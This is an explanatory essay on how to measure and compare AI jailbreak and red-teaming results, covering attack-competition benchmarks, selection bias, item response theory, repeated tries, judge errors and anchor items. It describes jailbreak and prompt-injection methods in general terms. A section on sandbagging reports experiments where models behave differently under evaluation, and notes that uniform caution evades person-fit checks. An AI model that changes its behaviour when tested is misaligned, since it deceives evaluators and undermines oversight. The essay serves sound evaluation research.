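Gray Swan, an AI security company, built a large benchmark from a competition it held with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, across 22 models and 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every scenario.

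The researchers filtered these successful attacks with a stricter model judge, which should have removed some of the first judge's false alarms. They then sampled up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, the maximum was 4,840 attacks. The benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART), has 4,700, so the models contributed nearly equal numbers of attacks.

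Benchmark scores look much worse than the competition results. In the competition, Gray Swan recorded a success rate of 1.47 per cent for the most robust model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the benchmark, one attack per scenario was enough to break the 19 models tested in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, and ten attacks broke most models in nearly all of them. The competition rate counts all the failed attempts, while the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on some model. The benchmark is therefore useful for estimating how well a model resists proven attacks, but not how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

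Dziemian and colleagues built their benchmark in a similar way from a later competition, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. They took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, but robust models had too few to fill their quota. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks in the benchmark were originally made against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model.

Which model an attack first beat matters because attacks transfer unevenly between models. The 44 attacks that beat Opus worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a similar pattern. In Dziemian and colleagues' benchmark, Opus failed on 2.5 per cent of the attacks, or about 67. At least half of the 44 attacks that had first beaten Opus worked on it again, so less than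 2 per cent of the items produced about a third of its failures. If testers had found more ways to beat Opus, the same model would have scored worse.

### Bias from selecting on one model

The effect of selection is easiest to see with equally vulnerable models. Suppose a team has 1,000 attacks, of which 100 always work on model A and the rest never do. The same is true of models B, C and D, but the four sets of 100 are unrelated, so about ten of the attacks that work on A will also work on B by chance.

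| Attacks the team keeps | Number | A's failure rate | B's failure rate | C's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Those that worked on A | 100 | 100% | about 10% | about 10% |
| Those that worked on A or B | about 190 | about 53% | about 53% | about 10% |
| Those that worked on D | 100 | about 10% | about 10% | about 10% |

Keeping the attacks that succeeded against A makes A look ten times as vulnerable as B. Adding those that succeeded against B makes A and B look equally vulnerable, but C, which might be a model released a year later, still looks five times as safe as either. Only the first and last rows compare all three models fairly, because the team chose the attacks in those rows without using any of the three.

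The third row resembles a comparison in Dziemian and colleagues' study. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was in the competition, failed on 45 per cent of the benchmark, while Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't, failed on 16 per cent. Some of the attacks were chosen because they had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this can't explain the whole gap. There were 41 scenarios with at most nine such attacks in each, or 369 in total. Even if all 369 had worked again, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have failed on about 36 per cent of the others. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore considerably more resistant to this set of attacks.

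Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this bias in tests of language understanding. They removed the questions that were easy for an "adversary" model from four question sets, then repeated this with 18 different adversaries. On one set, most models scored between 80 and 90 per cent before filtering, and none scored above 45 per cent after filtering with the strongest adversary. The models' ranking also changed depending on the adversary. When the adversary and the model under test came from the same base model, the tested model usually fell several places and never rose.

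The filtering also favoured questions that human annotators had disagreed on. A question with a wrong or debatable answer key looks difficult because good models often "fail" it. Similarly, an attack looks successful when a judge mistakes a safe reply for a dangerous one. Phang and colleagues suggest that using several adversaries might reduce the bias against any one model, but they don't expect it to solve the problem of disputed questions. The health service could address that problem by having its pharmacists rescore the replies blind.

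Phang and colleagues advise researchers to test a wide range of models and not to judge an item's difficulty by the adversary's own results. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) follow a similar principle in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They generated attacks with four small open models, kept the prompts that worked best on those models, and then tested other models. The table shows results for three ways of choosing 500 prompts, averaged over ten models not used in the selection. Two models count as "separated" if the 95 per cent intervals around their failure rates don't overlap.

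| How the researchers chose prompts | Average success rate | Pairs of models separated | Harmful goals covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53% | 87% | 95% |
| Those that beat the most development models | 82% | 71% | 78% |
| The best for each harmful goal in turn | 73% | 84% | 100% |

Selecting the strongest attacks was the worst way to distinguish between models, because those attacks succeeded against nearly all of them. Random selection was the best, but it distinguished only one more pair of models out of 45 than the goal-by-goal method. A team that wants to compare chatbots should therefore avoid keeping only its strongest attacks.

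Zhang and colleagues also checked whether their set was biased against models related to the ones used to build it. When they rebuilt the set without Llama models, the prompts' success rate on a larger Llama model changed only from 93.8 to 93.6 per cent. This effect is much smaller than the one Phang and colleagues found, perhaps because each prompt had to succeed against several models. But success rates above 90 per cent also left little room for a bias to show.

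A team that can't set aside any models for developing attacks could score each model without the attacks that were developed against it. This removes the most obvious unfairness but creates another, because Opus's score would then exclude the 44 attacks most likely to succeed against it, while every other model's score would still include them. Another option is to keep a random sample of all attempts, including failures, and score it separately. Most of these items would be easy, but none would have been chosen because it succeeded against a particular model.

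### Difficulty, discrimination and information

Once a team has results from many models, it can use item response theory to find out which items are useful. This is a family of statistical models, developed for examinations, that estimates the difficulty of items and the standing of test-takers on one scale. Here the test-takers are AI models, and a safe reply counts as a correct answer. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a safe reply is

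P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The symbol θ stands for how safe the model is, and b is the item's difficulty on the same scale. A model with θ equal to b has a 50 per cent chance of passing. The discrimination, a, controls how sharply that chance rises as models get safer. An item with high discrimination separates models just below its difficulty from those just above it, while all models have almost the same chance of passing an item with discrimination near zero.

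The formula also shows how much a single reply reveals about a model, which statisticians call the item's information:

information = a²P(1 − P).

Take an item with a = 2 and b = 0.5:

| Model's safety, θ | Chance of a safe reply | Information |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 2% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 2.5 | 98% | 0.07 |

The item is most informative when the result is hardest to predict. A model at 2.5 will almost certainly pass, so we learn very little when it does. Halving the discrimination to 1 would cut the maximum information to 0.25.

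Information adds up across items, and the standard error of a model's estimated θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Ten items like this one give a standard error of 0.32 for a model at θ = 0.5, but 1.19 for a safer model at θ = 2.5. The team would need about 140 such items to measure the safer model with a standard error of 0.32.

Valuing items this way works for comparing models but can mislead a team that wants to find dangers. An item that every model fails doesn't show which model is safest, and in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) removed items on which all their models got the same result. If every chatbot on the market endorsed the same fatal dose, this step would delete the health service's most urgent finding. Such items belong on a separate list of failures to fix.

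### What safety benchmarks have in common

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied the two-parameter model to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks totalling 5,255 items. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then looked for common factors in the abilities of the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance, two explained 69 per cent and three explained 77 per cent.

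The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had a strong negative correlation with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. A developer could therefore raise its average across many safety benchmarks by making its model refuse more requests of every kind.

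The number and meaning of the factors are less certain. One of the statistical checks favoured two factors instead of three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries, not established properties. Each group of benchmarks was also scored differently. The four in the refusal group were scored by language models, the two in the truthfulness group by two other kinds of trained software, and the two in the contextual harm group by a search for set phrases. Some of the apparent structure may therefore come from the scoring methods. Rescoring all eight benchmarks with the same method would help to show whether it does.

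### Testing with fewer items

In adaptive testing, a computer chooses each item based on the results so far. It starts by assuming that the model is average and picks the item with the most information at that level. The computer raises its estimate of θ and usually chooses a harder item when the model passes, and does the reverse when the model fails. It stops when the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out.

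Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from about ten adaptively chosen items, 97 to 99 per cent fewer than the full benchmarks contain. These estimates had 18 to 34 per cent less error than estimates from ten random items. The advantage shrank as tests got longer. With 50 items, random selection estimated scores at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

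Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried a similar method on six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models for each. They fitted the item parameters without ten of the models, then measured how well a short test reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of those ten. Their target was an agreement of 0.90, where 1 means an identical ranking.

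| Benchmark | Items in full | Adaptive items needed | Agreement with as many random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | More than 3,000 | 0.97 |

Adaptive testing cut the number of items by 80 to 99.9 per cent on the benchmarks where it reached the target. But on HarmBench, 17 random items did slightly better than 17 adaptive ones, and on SafetyBench the adaptive method reached an agreement of only 0.82 using 3,000 items. The 29 models available for SafetyBench may have been too few to estimate the properties of more than 11,000 items.

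The two studies seem to disagree about HarmBench because they measured different things. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mainly looked at how closely a short test predicted each model's score, while Spagliardi and colleagues looked only at the order of the models. Rankings are often easier to recover because models that are far apart stay in order even when their scores are imprecise. Random selection is therefore a sensible method to try first. It takes almost no effort and needs no statistical model, and a more complicated method is worth using only if it performs better.

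A short test also has all the faults of the full one. If ten items reproduce a HarmBench score, the 286 others were mostly redundant for that purpose, but the score may still not predict how safe a model is in use.

#### Unstable estimates

School examinations may have thousands of test-takers, while even the largest of these studies had fewer than 200. With so few, an item may by chance appear to separate safe models from unsafe ones perfectly, and the estimate of its discrimination then grows without limit. Adaptive testing makes this worse because it selects the items with the highest estimates.

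Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the problem by splitting their models into two halves. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked the same items in the other. The items kept only 28 per cent of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38 per cent on HarmBench. They then used regularisation, which pulls extreme estimates towards typical values unless the data strongly support them. This raised the figures to 68 and 76 per cent, so the estimates for the selected items were still too high.

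The health service might be able to test only a dozen chatbots, far too few for this kind of analysis. It could instead record how many chatbots fail each item and check that those chatbots also tend to do badly on the other items. If only the chatbots that are safest overall fail an item, its scoring rule may be wrong and is worth checking.

Estimates are also imprecise for the safest models. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of the 77 models gave safe replies more than 95 per cent of the time. Spagliardi and colleagues report that these models' θ estimates from item response theory still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. This allows a finer ranking, but a model with a score of 0.999 has failed only about one item in 1,000, so a single different reply could change its θ a lot. Small differences among the safest models may therefore not be real.

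### Detecting models that behave differently in tests

Item difficulty can also help reveal sandbagging, where a model misleads evaluators by behaving differently in a test. A model that passes very hard items but fails easy ones has an unlikely pattern of results, even if its total score is ordinary. Examiners use statistics called person-fit measures to find such patterns, which may indicate cheating or careless answers.

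Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on HarmBench by telling models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction covered every item. In others it covered only the model's weakest category of harm, or only prompts with a trigger phrase. The researchers set the person-fit check so that it wrongly flagged 10 per cent of ordinary models. It flagged 90 per cent of the runs where the instruction covered one category and 97 per cent of those where it covered prompts with a trigger phrase, but only 35 per cent of those where it covered every item.

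The check misses many of these last runs because a model that is cautious about everything looks like a safer model. Comparing the model's estimated θ with an earlier estimate caught 84 per cent of them. The two checks together caught 94 to 97 per cent of the runs with each kind of sandbagging in the experiment, but the second works only if the evaluator already has an estimate made when the same model wasn't sandbagging.

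If few models sandbag, a false alarm rate of 10 per cent can mean that most flagged models are honest. Suppose five out of 100 models are cautious only in their weakest category. The person-fit check would flag four or five of them, along with nine or ten honest models. A flag is a reason to investigate a model, but it doesn't prove deception. The models in the experiment were also following a simple instruction. A model that had learned to hide its behaviour might spread its extra caution across categories in a more plausible way.

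The health service may find a related method more useful in everyday work. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared 16 online services' replies to 500 chosen items with earlier replies, and identified 13 of the 14 distinct models behind the services. The health service could use the same comparison to detect that its supplier had replaced the model without saying so.

### Ageing and leakage

Items become less informative as models improve. The Anthropic Red Team attacks date from 2022, and most of the models in Spagliardi and colleagues' study resisted nearly all of them. In the formula, θ has moved far above b for these models, so the information has fallen towards zero. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that an item's difficulty and discrimination describe how a particular group of models responded to it, so a team has to estimate them again when the models change.

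A failure rate can fall without models becoming safer in general. Developers may have trained a model on the test items, deliberately or because the items had spread across the internet. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warns that a new system may withstand the attacks from earlier evaluations and still be vulnerable to new ones. It therefore recommends attacks designed for the system under test.

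Held-back families can help tell real improvement from leakage. Suppose the health service has 100 public items and 100 secret ones, and a chatbot used to fail 30 per cent of each. After an update, it fails 5 per cent of the public items and 25 per cent of the secret ones. The 20-point gap is about twice its margin of error, so the developer has probably blocked the published attacks without fixing much of the underlying weakness. Staff should assign families to the two sets at random, or the secret set may simply be harder.

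Secrecy makes a test harder for outsiders to check. Dziemian and colleagues compromised by publishing their testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model, while withholding the rest from the public. This limits misuse but leaves the public items of little use for testing the strongest models. They also gave each developer the attacks on its own models to help it improve those models. Once a developer has trained on those attacks, its models' later scores on the same items will partly reflect that training.

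The other defence is to add new items. Gray Swan planned to keep the ART benchmark as a private leaderboard and refresh it through further competitions, and Dziemian and colleagues aim for quarterly updates. Zhang and colleagues can regenerate their set by running their software again. When they did this without any of the original prompts, only four of the 45 pairs of models changed order. A team that replaces items should keep some old ones unchanged as anchor items to link the new scale to the old.

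An item can be kept after it is retired from the score. The health service could still run the nurse's attack after every update to check that the old fault hasn't returned, but leave the result out of comparisons between chatbots.

### Whether a conversation can be an item

Most of these methods assume that an item stays the same for every model, but an attack like the nurse's changes with each reply. Researchers have fixed different parts of the conversation, so their tests measure slightly different things.

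Dziemian and colleagues wrote the opening of each conversation in advance. The attacker could read this opening and then insert one piece of text, such as an email for the agent to read. This gave every model the same history and made the attack easy to repeat. But the attacker could not respond to what the agent did next, and the researchers say they did not study attacks that escalate over several turns.

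Zhang and colleagues froze whole conversations, including the original model's replies. For the nurse's attack, this would mean showing a new chatbot the first eleven exchanges as if it had written the old chatbot's replies, then sending the twelfth message. The item would test whether the new chatbot continues down a dangerous path, but not whether it would have started down it. In their data, conversations made with one model worked about as well on other models, which is encouraging, but they tested only four small models and one method of attack.

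A third option is to fix the goal and the attacker. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which a program attacks an AI agent over several turns and adapts as it goes. In a baseline test on one model, the attacker made 50 attempts at each scenario. It succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in seven scenarios, between 22 and 48 per cent in five, and less than 20 per cent in nine. Three of those nine had no successes, although by the rule of three their true rates could be as high as 6 per cent.

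These scenarios work as test items because they have a fixed goal, a fixed rule for success and a wide range of difficulty. But the difficulty depends on both the scenario and the attacker. If the team replaces the attacking program with a better one, every scenario becomes harder to pass, and the new results no longer fit the old scale.

One solution is to add the attacker's skill, s, to the formula:

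P = σ(a(θ − b − s)).

With a = 2, b = 0.5 and θ = 1.5, the chance of a safe result is 88 per cent against an attacker of average skill (s = 0) and 50 per cent against one with s = 1. To estimate all these quantities, the team needs attackers whose targets overlap. If one expert attacks only one chatbot and nobody else attacks it, the team cannot tell from the results whether the expert is skilled or the chatbot is weak.

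Neither of the two 2026 studies of item response theory included attackers who adapt, so it is unclear how well an item response model would fit their attacks. A single skill level may not be enough to describe an attacker, since someone who is good at patient persuasion may be poor at technical tricks. Until someone tests this, it is safer to report results for fixed items and adaptive attacks separately. Anthropic does this in one of its system cards (the documents it publishes about new models), which has one section for results on the ART benchmark and another for robustness against adaptive attackers.

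## Comparing results across studies

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published attack success rates, even when accurate, often don't justify conclusions about which system is safer or which method of attack is stronger. For example, if attacks succeeded 12 per cent of the time against one chatbot and 30 per cent against another, the first chatbot would not necessarily be safer.

### Two conditions for a fair comparison

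Suppose 65 per cent of patients survive for two years on a new treatment, and 40 per cent survive for three years on the old one. Even if both figures are correct, they don't show that the new treatment is better. Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical example of this kind to introduce two conditions for comparing rates. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two rates estimate quantities that can sensibly be compared, unlike two-year and three-year survival. *Measurement validity* means that each rate accurately measures its quantity. If either condition fails, a larger sample does not make the comparison valid.

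To check that a comparison of two rates is coherent, a reader has to compare the threat models behind them. These cover what counts as a successful attack, which population of harmful requests each rate represents, and the conditions of the attacks, including whether attackers can practise on the target or only on another model.

Researchers also differ in how they combine several attempts at one goal into a single verdict. Suppose three attack methods are each tried on the same 90 requests, and each succeeds on a different 30. A researcher who counts a request as broken if any method works will report a success rate of 100 per cent, while one who reports only the best single method will report 33 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers that used the name "Top-1" for each of these measures.

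Results from two studies that use the same procedure aren't comparable if a developer has trained its new model on the test. Comparable studies also don't always need identical procedures. A team comparing toxic replies in English and French needs different prompts for each language, but it should use one definition of toxicity for both.

### One try and many tries

In one published comparison, a new jailbreak method had a success rate of 0.89 and an established method had 0.31. The researchers concluded that the new method was more effective. But they had collected 392 replies to each request for the new method, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. For the established method they judged a single reply. If every try has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is

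1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98 per cent.

The new method may still be better, but these figures don't show it. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which the researchers could have tried 392 of the 500 attack versions that the established method had produced for each request.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 replies to each request under every setting. On the main model they report, the single-try rate stayed near 20 per cent under nearly all settings. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose steeply as the settings allowed more randomness. An invented example with 100 requests shows how both can be true:

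| How success varies between requests | Rate with one try | Rate with 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 requests always work and 80 never do | 20% | 20% |
| 40 requests work half the time and 60 never do | 20% | 40% |
| Every request works one time in five | 20% | Almost 100% |

In the real experiment, more randomness made many requests less likely to work on a single try, but it also left fewer requests with almost no chance of working. Researchers therefore can't calculate a many-try rate from the average single-try rate alone, and need several replies to each request.

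*The Great Pretender* (2026) describes *SABER*, a method that fits a standard curve to how success rates vary between requests. It can then use 100 replies to predict the success rate over 1,000 tries. This saves money, but the prediction depends heavily on requests that seem never to work. By the rule of three, a request that fails 100 times out of 100 could still have a 3 per cent chance of success on each try, in which case it would almost certainly work at least once in 1,000 tries.

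Unequal numbers of tries can also make a sophisticated attack look better than it is. A large study of 17 jailbreak methods gave each method about 50 tries per request but gave the plain requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in that study, using a highly random sampling setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The study had reported 88% for its best specialised method and less than 60% for most of the others. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is uncertain. Still, anyone who proposes a new method should first show that it beats sending the plain request equally often.

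*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reversed the ranking of two jailbreak methods by changing the number of tries. The first method succeeded on 32 per cent of requests with one reply to each, and the second on 64 per cent with up to 25. When both were allowed up to five replies per request, the first succeeded on 66 per cent and the second on 16 per cent. The change also cut the second method's separate starting points from five to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. The study used only 50 requests and did not repeat the full experiment.

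They also sent Llama 2 each of 50 plain harmful requests 100 times, at their software's default level of randomness. With one reply per request, none had succeeded. With 100 replies, half succeeded at least once according to a language model judge, and about 42 per cent did according to an informal check by hand. These are old, small models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But the experiment shows that a model may refuse a request once and comply with the same request later.

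The right number of tries depends on the threat. For the health service, a single-try success rate applies to a worried parent who asks one question, while a 100-try rate applies to someone determined to get a dangerous answer. A graph of the success rate against the number of tries would cover both.

### Harmless goals and unreliable judges

Two studies that count tries in the same way can still measure different things, because the requests in one may not be harmful. The study of 17 methods used ten requests about political activities, which it presented as violations of OpenAI's policy, and reported success rates above 0.80 for this category on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the requests with the policy's text and judged that complying would clearly break the policy in one case, would be borderline in seven and would clearly not break it in two. Many of the requests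 only asked whether the model could do something, such as draft policy proposals for an unnamed candidate, so a model could answer "yes, tell me more" without having done anything wrong.

Failure rates for different kinds of harm are also hard to compare. If a chatbot fails more often on requests about hate speech than on requests about crime, it may be weaker on hate speech, or the hate speech requests may be harder. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The comparison makes sense if both sets of requests are samples of what real users ask, because the rates then measure how often each failure occurs in use.

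The choice of judge can change which system looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study that scored attacks on two Claude models with two judges. Under a rule-based judge, attacks succeeded 24 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku and 40 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet.

Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger gap for attacks that translate a request into a less common language and translate the reply back. These attacks succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time when a program checked for refusal phrases, but only 2.7 per cent when a language model checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. They ranked first of eight attacks on the first measure and last on the second. The researchers examined the 50 final replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back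 into English, so they contained no refusal but didn't help the attacker.

Correcting for judge error cannot by itself reconcile these two figures, because the correction assumes that both judges define success in the same way. Here, one judge searches for refusal phrases and the other checks whether the reply gives useful help. The researchers would first have to choose one definition, then label replies by hand to measure how accurately each judge applied it. Some conclusions depended less on the choice of judge. Vicuna, for example, had the highest overall success rate of the three models whichever judge was used.

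### What detailed logs can rescue

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often cannot fix a bad comparison afterwards unless they recorded every attempt in detail. How much they can fix also depends on how the campaigns were run.

Two open-ended campaigns are the hardest to compare. When testers at the health service's second open evening flagged half as many dangerous replies, nobody could tell whether the chatbot had improved. If the logs contain every transcript, the pharmacists can score both evenings under one written rule, without knowing which evening each transcript came from. Staff can also count how many testers caused at least one failure in their first 30 messages, which removes the effect of longer sessions. But they cannot recover the attacks that the second group never thought of, so even with perfect logs they can only say how two particular groups fared. They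 can learn more by repeating each attack that previously caused a failure on the updated chatbot to see which known faults remain.

Two structured campaigns are much easier to compare. In the health service's scripted run, the chatbot gave unsafe advice in 48 of 480 conversations, affecting 22 of 40 drugs, or 55 per cent. Suppose another service tests its own chatbot on the same 40 drugs, under the same rule and with the same judge, but holds only four conversations about each drug instead of 12, chosen at random from the same 12 combinations of tactic and patient profile. If it reports failures for 14 drugs, or 35 per cent, its chatbot may look safer only because it was tested less.

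The health service can use its logs to work out what it would have reported with four conversations per drug. If c of a drug's 12 conversations were unsafe, the chance that a random four include at least one of them is

1 − (ways to choose 4 from the 12 − c safe conversations) / (ways to choose 4 from all 12).

This is 33 per cent for a drug with one unsafe conversation, 75 per cent for a drug with three and 86 per cent for a drug with four. Suppose ten drugs had one unsafe conversation, ten had three and two had four, which adds up to 48. The expected results are then:

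| Conversations per drug | Drugs with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 12 | 55% |

The fair comparison is therefore 31 per cent against 35 per cent, and chance could easily explain the difference. The health service could make this calculation only because it had a record of each conversation.

Results from an open-ended campaign and a structured one can be made only partly comparable. Anthropic's crowdworkers rated about 35 per cent of their own attacks as successful, while STAR's testers got the model to break the assigned rule in 26 to 29 per cent of their attacks on demographic groups. A researcher with both sets of transcripts could have one panel score them all under STAR's rules, then compare only attacks on the same topics. This would remove the difference in how success was judged and much of the difference in goals, but not the effect of letting the crowdworkers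 choose requests they thought would work. The two campaigns also attacked different models about two years apart, so any remaining gap could come from the models, the testers or the instructions.

### HarmBench and its successors

Researchers can avoid most of these repairs by agreeing on the test conditions beforehand. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that earlier papers on automated red-teaming used at least nine different set-ups and rarely compared the same methods. They therefore wrote descriptions of 510 harmful behaviours for attacks to try to elicit, 400 in text and 110 involving images, and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences in a single set-up.

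Earlier papers let models write replies of different lengths, and Mazeika and colleagues found that this previously overlooked difference alone could change a success rate by up to 30 per cent. They fixed the length at 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They also tested possible judges on awkward replies, such as ones that begin with a refusal and then comply, or that are harmful but unrelated to the request. Many judges from earlier papers did badly. They set aside 100 behaviours for developing attacks and defences and kept 410 for the final test.

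Testing with the common set-up showed that no attack worked on every model, no defence stopped every attack, and larger models were not more robust than smaller ones. Combining papers that used nine different set-ups could not have established these broad findings.

But fixed conditions can hide measurement errors. Success rates fell as replies got longer, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that adding text to the end of a dangerous answer should rarely make it safe. They think the judges may have made different errors on long and short replies. If so, a standard length makes the results more consistent without making the judge more accurate. HarmBench also has each model choose its most likely next word, which normally produces the same reply each time a prompt is run. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) calls this common practice unrealistic, because real systems usually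 reply with some randomness.

Later projects standardise other parts of the process. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) turns published papers into working attacks, 30 so far, and runs them all on AdvBench with the same judge and success rule. But each attack keeps the settings from its original paper, so attacks that make more attempts may still have an advantage. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to break their safeguards reliably. Cost is a sensible unit when money is the only limit on how often attackers can try, but prices change, and a new technique can make an old estimate far too high.

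#### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, compares each system's rate of unsafe replies with and without jailbreaks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open models, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. On average, 11.08 per cent of replies to the plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65 per cent of replies to the rewritten ones. The difference, called the "resilience gap", was 7.57 percentage points.

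In version 0.5 of the benchmark, the gap was 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn against concluding from the smaller gap in version 1.0 that models had become much harder to jailbreak, because the two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges. The choice of models alone makes a large difference. The three smaller models in version 1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. With five models like the smaller ones and three like the larger ones, the overall average would have been about 13 points.

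The judge is another source of doubt. On replies that people had labelled, it missed 16.4 per cent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones. These rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge with them would flag at least 37.9 per cent of any large batch, and this one flagged fewer than 19 per cent. The labelled replies were probably harder to judge than the rest. Readers therefore cannot use the error rates to correct the benchmark's scores, and Maple and colleagues say that the unsafe-reply rates should not be treated as precise.

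MLCommons grades each system by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a fixed reference system. Maple and colleagues expect this to offset part of the judge's error, but wrongly flagged replies do not cancel out in a ratio. Suppose the reference system fails 2 per cent of the time and another system fails 10 per cent of the time, a ratio of five. With a judge that catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe replies, the measured rates would be 6.7 and 13.5 per cent. The ratio would fall to about two, and the grade would rise from "Poor" to "Fair".

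Maple and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the success rates of some published attacks, and they give several possible reasons. Some papers count any reply without a refusal as a success, while others require the reply to fulfil the harmful request. Newer models may also resist old attacks, and an attack tuned to one model may work poorly on others.

### Linking two studies with anchor items

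Two studies can be comparable even if only some of their items are the same. Item response theory puts a model's safety and an item's difficulty on one scale, but each study usually sets its zero point at the average of its own models. A score of 0.9 in a study of very safe models may therefore indicate a safer model than a score of 1.2 in a study of less safe ones. Anchor items, which both studies use unchanged, show how far apart the zero points are.

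Suppose the anchor items have an average difficulty of 0.4 in study 1 and −0.1 in study 2. The items are the same, so they look easier in study 2 because its models are safer on average. If the difficulties are equally spread out in both studies, the scales differ only by

0.4 − (−0.1) = 0.5.

Adding 0.5 to every score and difficulty in study 2 puts them on the scale of study 1. A system that scored 0.9 in study 2 then has a score of 1.4, which is higher than that of a system that scored 1.2 in study 1. The adjustment does not change the predicted results. On an item with a discrimination of 1 and the average anchor difficulty, the system from study 2 has a 73 per cent chance of giving a safe reply both before and after the adjustment. The system from study 1 has a 69 per cent chance, so on these figures the system from study 2 has a small lead.

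If the spreads differ, a simple shift is not enough. Let A be the standard deviation of the anchor difficulties in study 1 divided by that in study 2. Then

score on scale 1 = A × score on scale 2 + (mean difficulty in study 1 − A × mean difficulty in study 2).

The standard deviations are 0.8 in study 1 and 1.0 in study 2, so A is 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8. The system at 0.9 moves to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.48 = 1.2 and only ties with its rival.

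The link is also uncertain because anchors don't all shift by the same amount. If the shifts of ten anchors have a standard deviation of 0.4, the margin of error on their average is about ±0.25. This is larger than the 0.2 lead in the example, even before allowing for uncertainty in the two systems' own scores. Forty anchors would reduce the margin to ±0.12.

#### When anchors fail

The method assumes that models of equal overall ability have the same chance of passing each anchor item, whichever study they were in. Examiners call a violation of this assumption differential item functioning.

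Suppose nine of the ten anchors shift by 0.3 and the tenth shifts by 2.3, perhaps because developers in study 2 had trained their models on that item. The average shift is still 0.5, but without the tenth item it is 0.3, and the system at 0.9 moves to 1.2 instead of 1.4, so its lead came entirely from that item. Researchers should look at each anchor's shift separately and report the result with and without any that stand out. If all ten have leaked, they may all shift together, and researchers could not detect the problem from the anchors alone. The studies would then need a second set of anchors that developers have never seen.

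Attacks also affect weak and strong models differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Maple and colleagues explain that when a jailbreak disguises a request in code, a weak model may reply harmlessly because it cannot decode the request, while a more capable model decodes it and complies unless its training covers such disguises. If the anchors include many items of this kind, the link will make weak models look safer than they are. In the MLCommons benchmark, several larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to plain requests. The researchers could not tell whether the models had detected the attacks or failed to decode them, or whether the judge had misclassified the replies.

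Anchors give wrong answers in other cases too:

- *The judges differ.* If the judge in study 2 is more lenient, the anchors look easier there, and the link mistakes leniency for safety.
- *The conditions differ.* If study 2 allows ten tries per item and study 1 allows one, the anchors look harder in study 2, and the link makes its systems look less safe.
- *The anchors cover only part of the test.* Anchors about drug doses cannot show how two sets of questions about chest pain compare.
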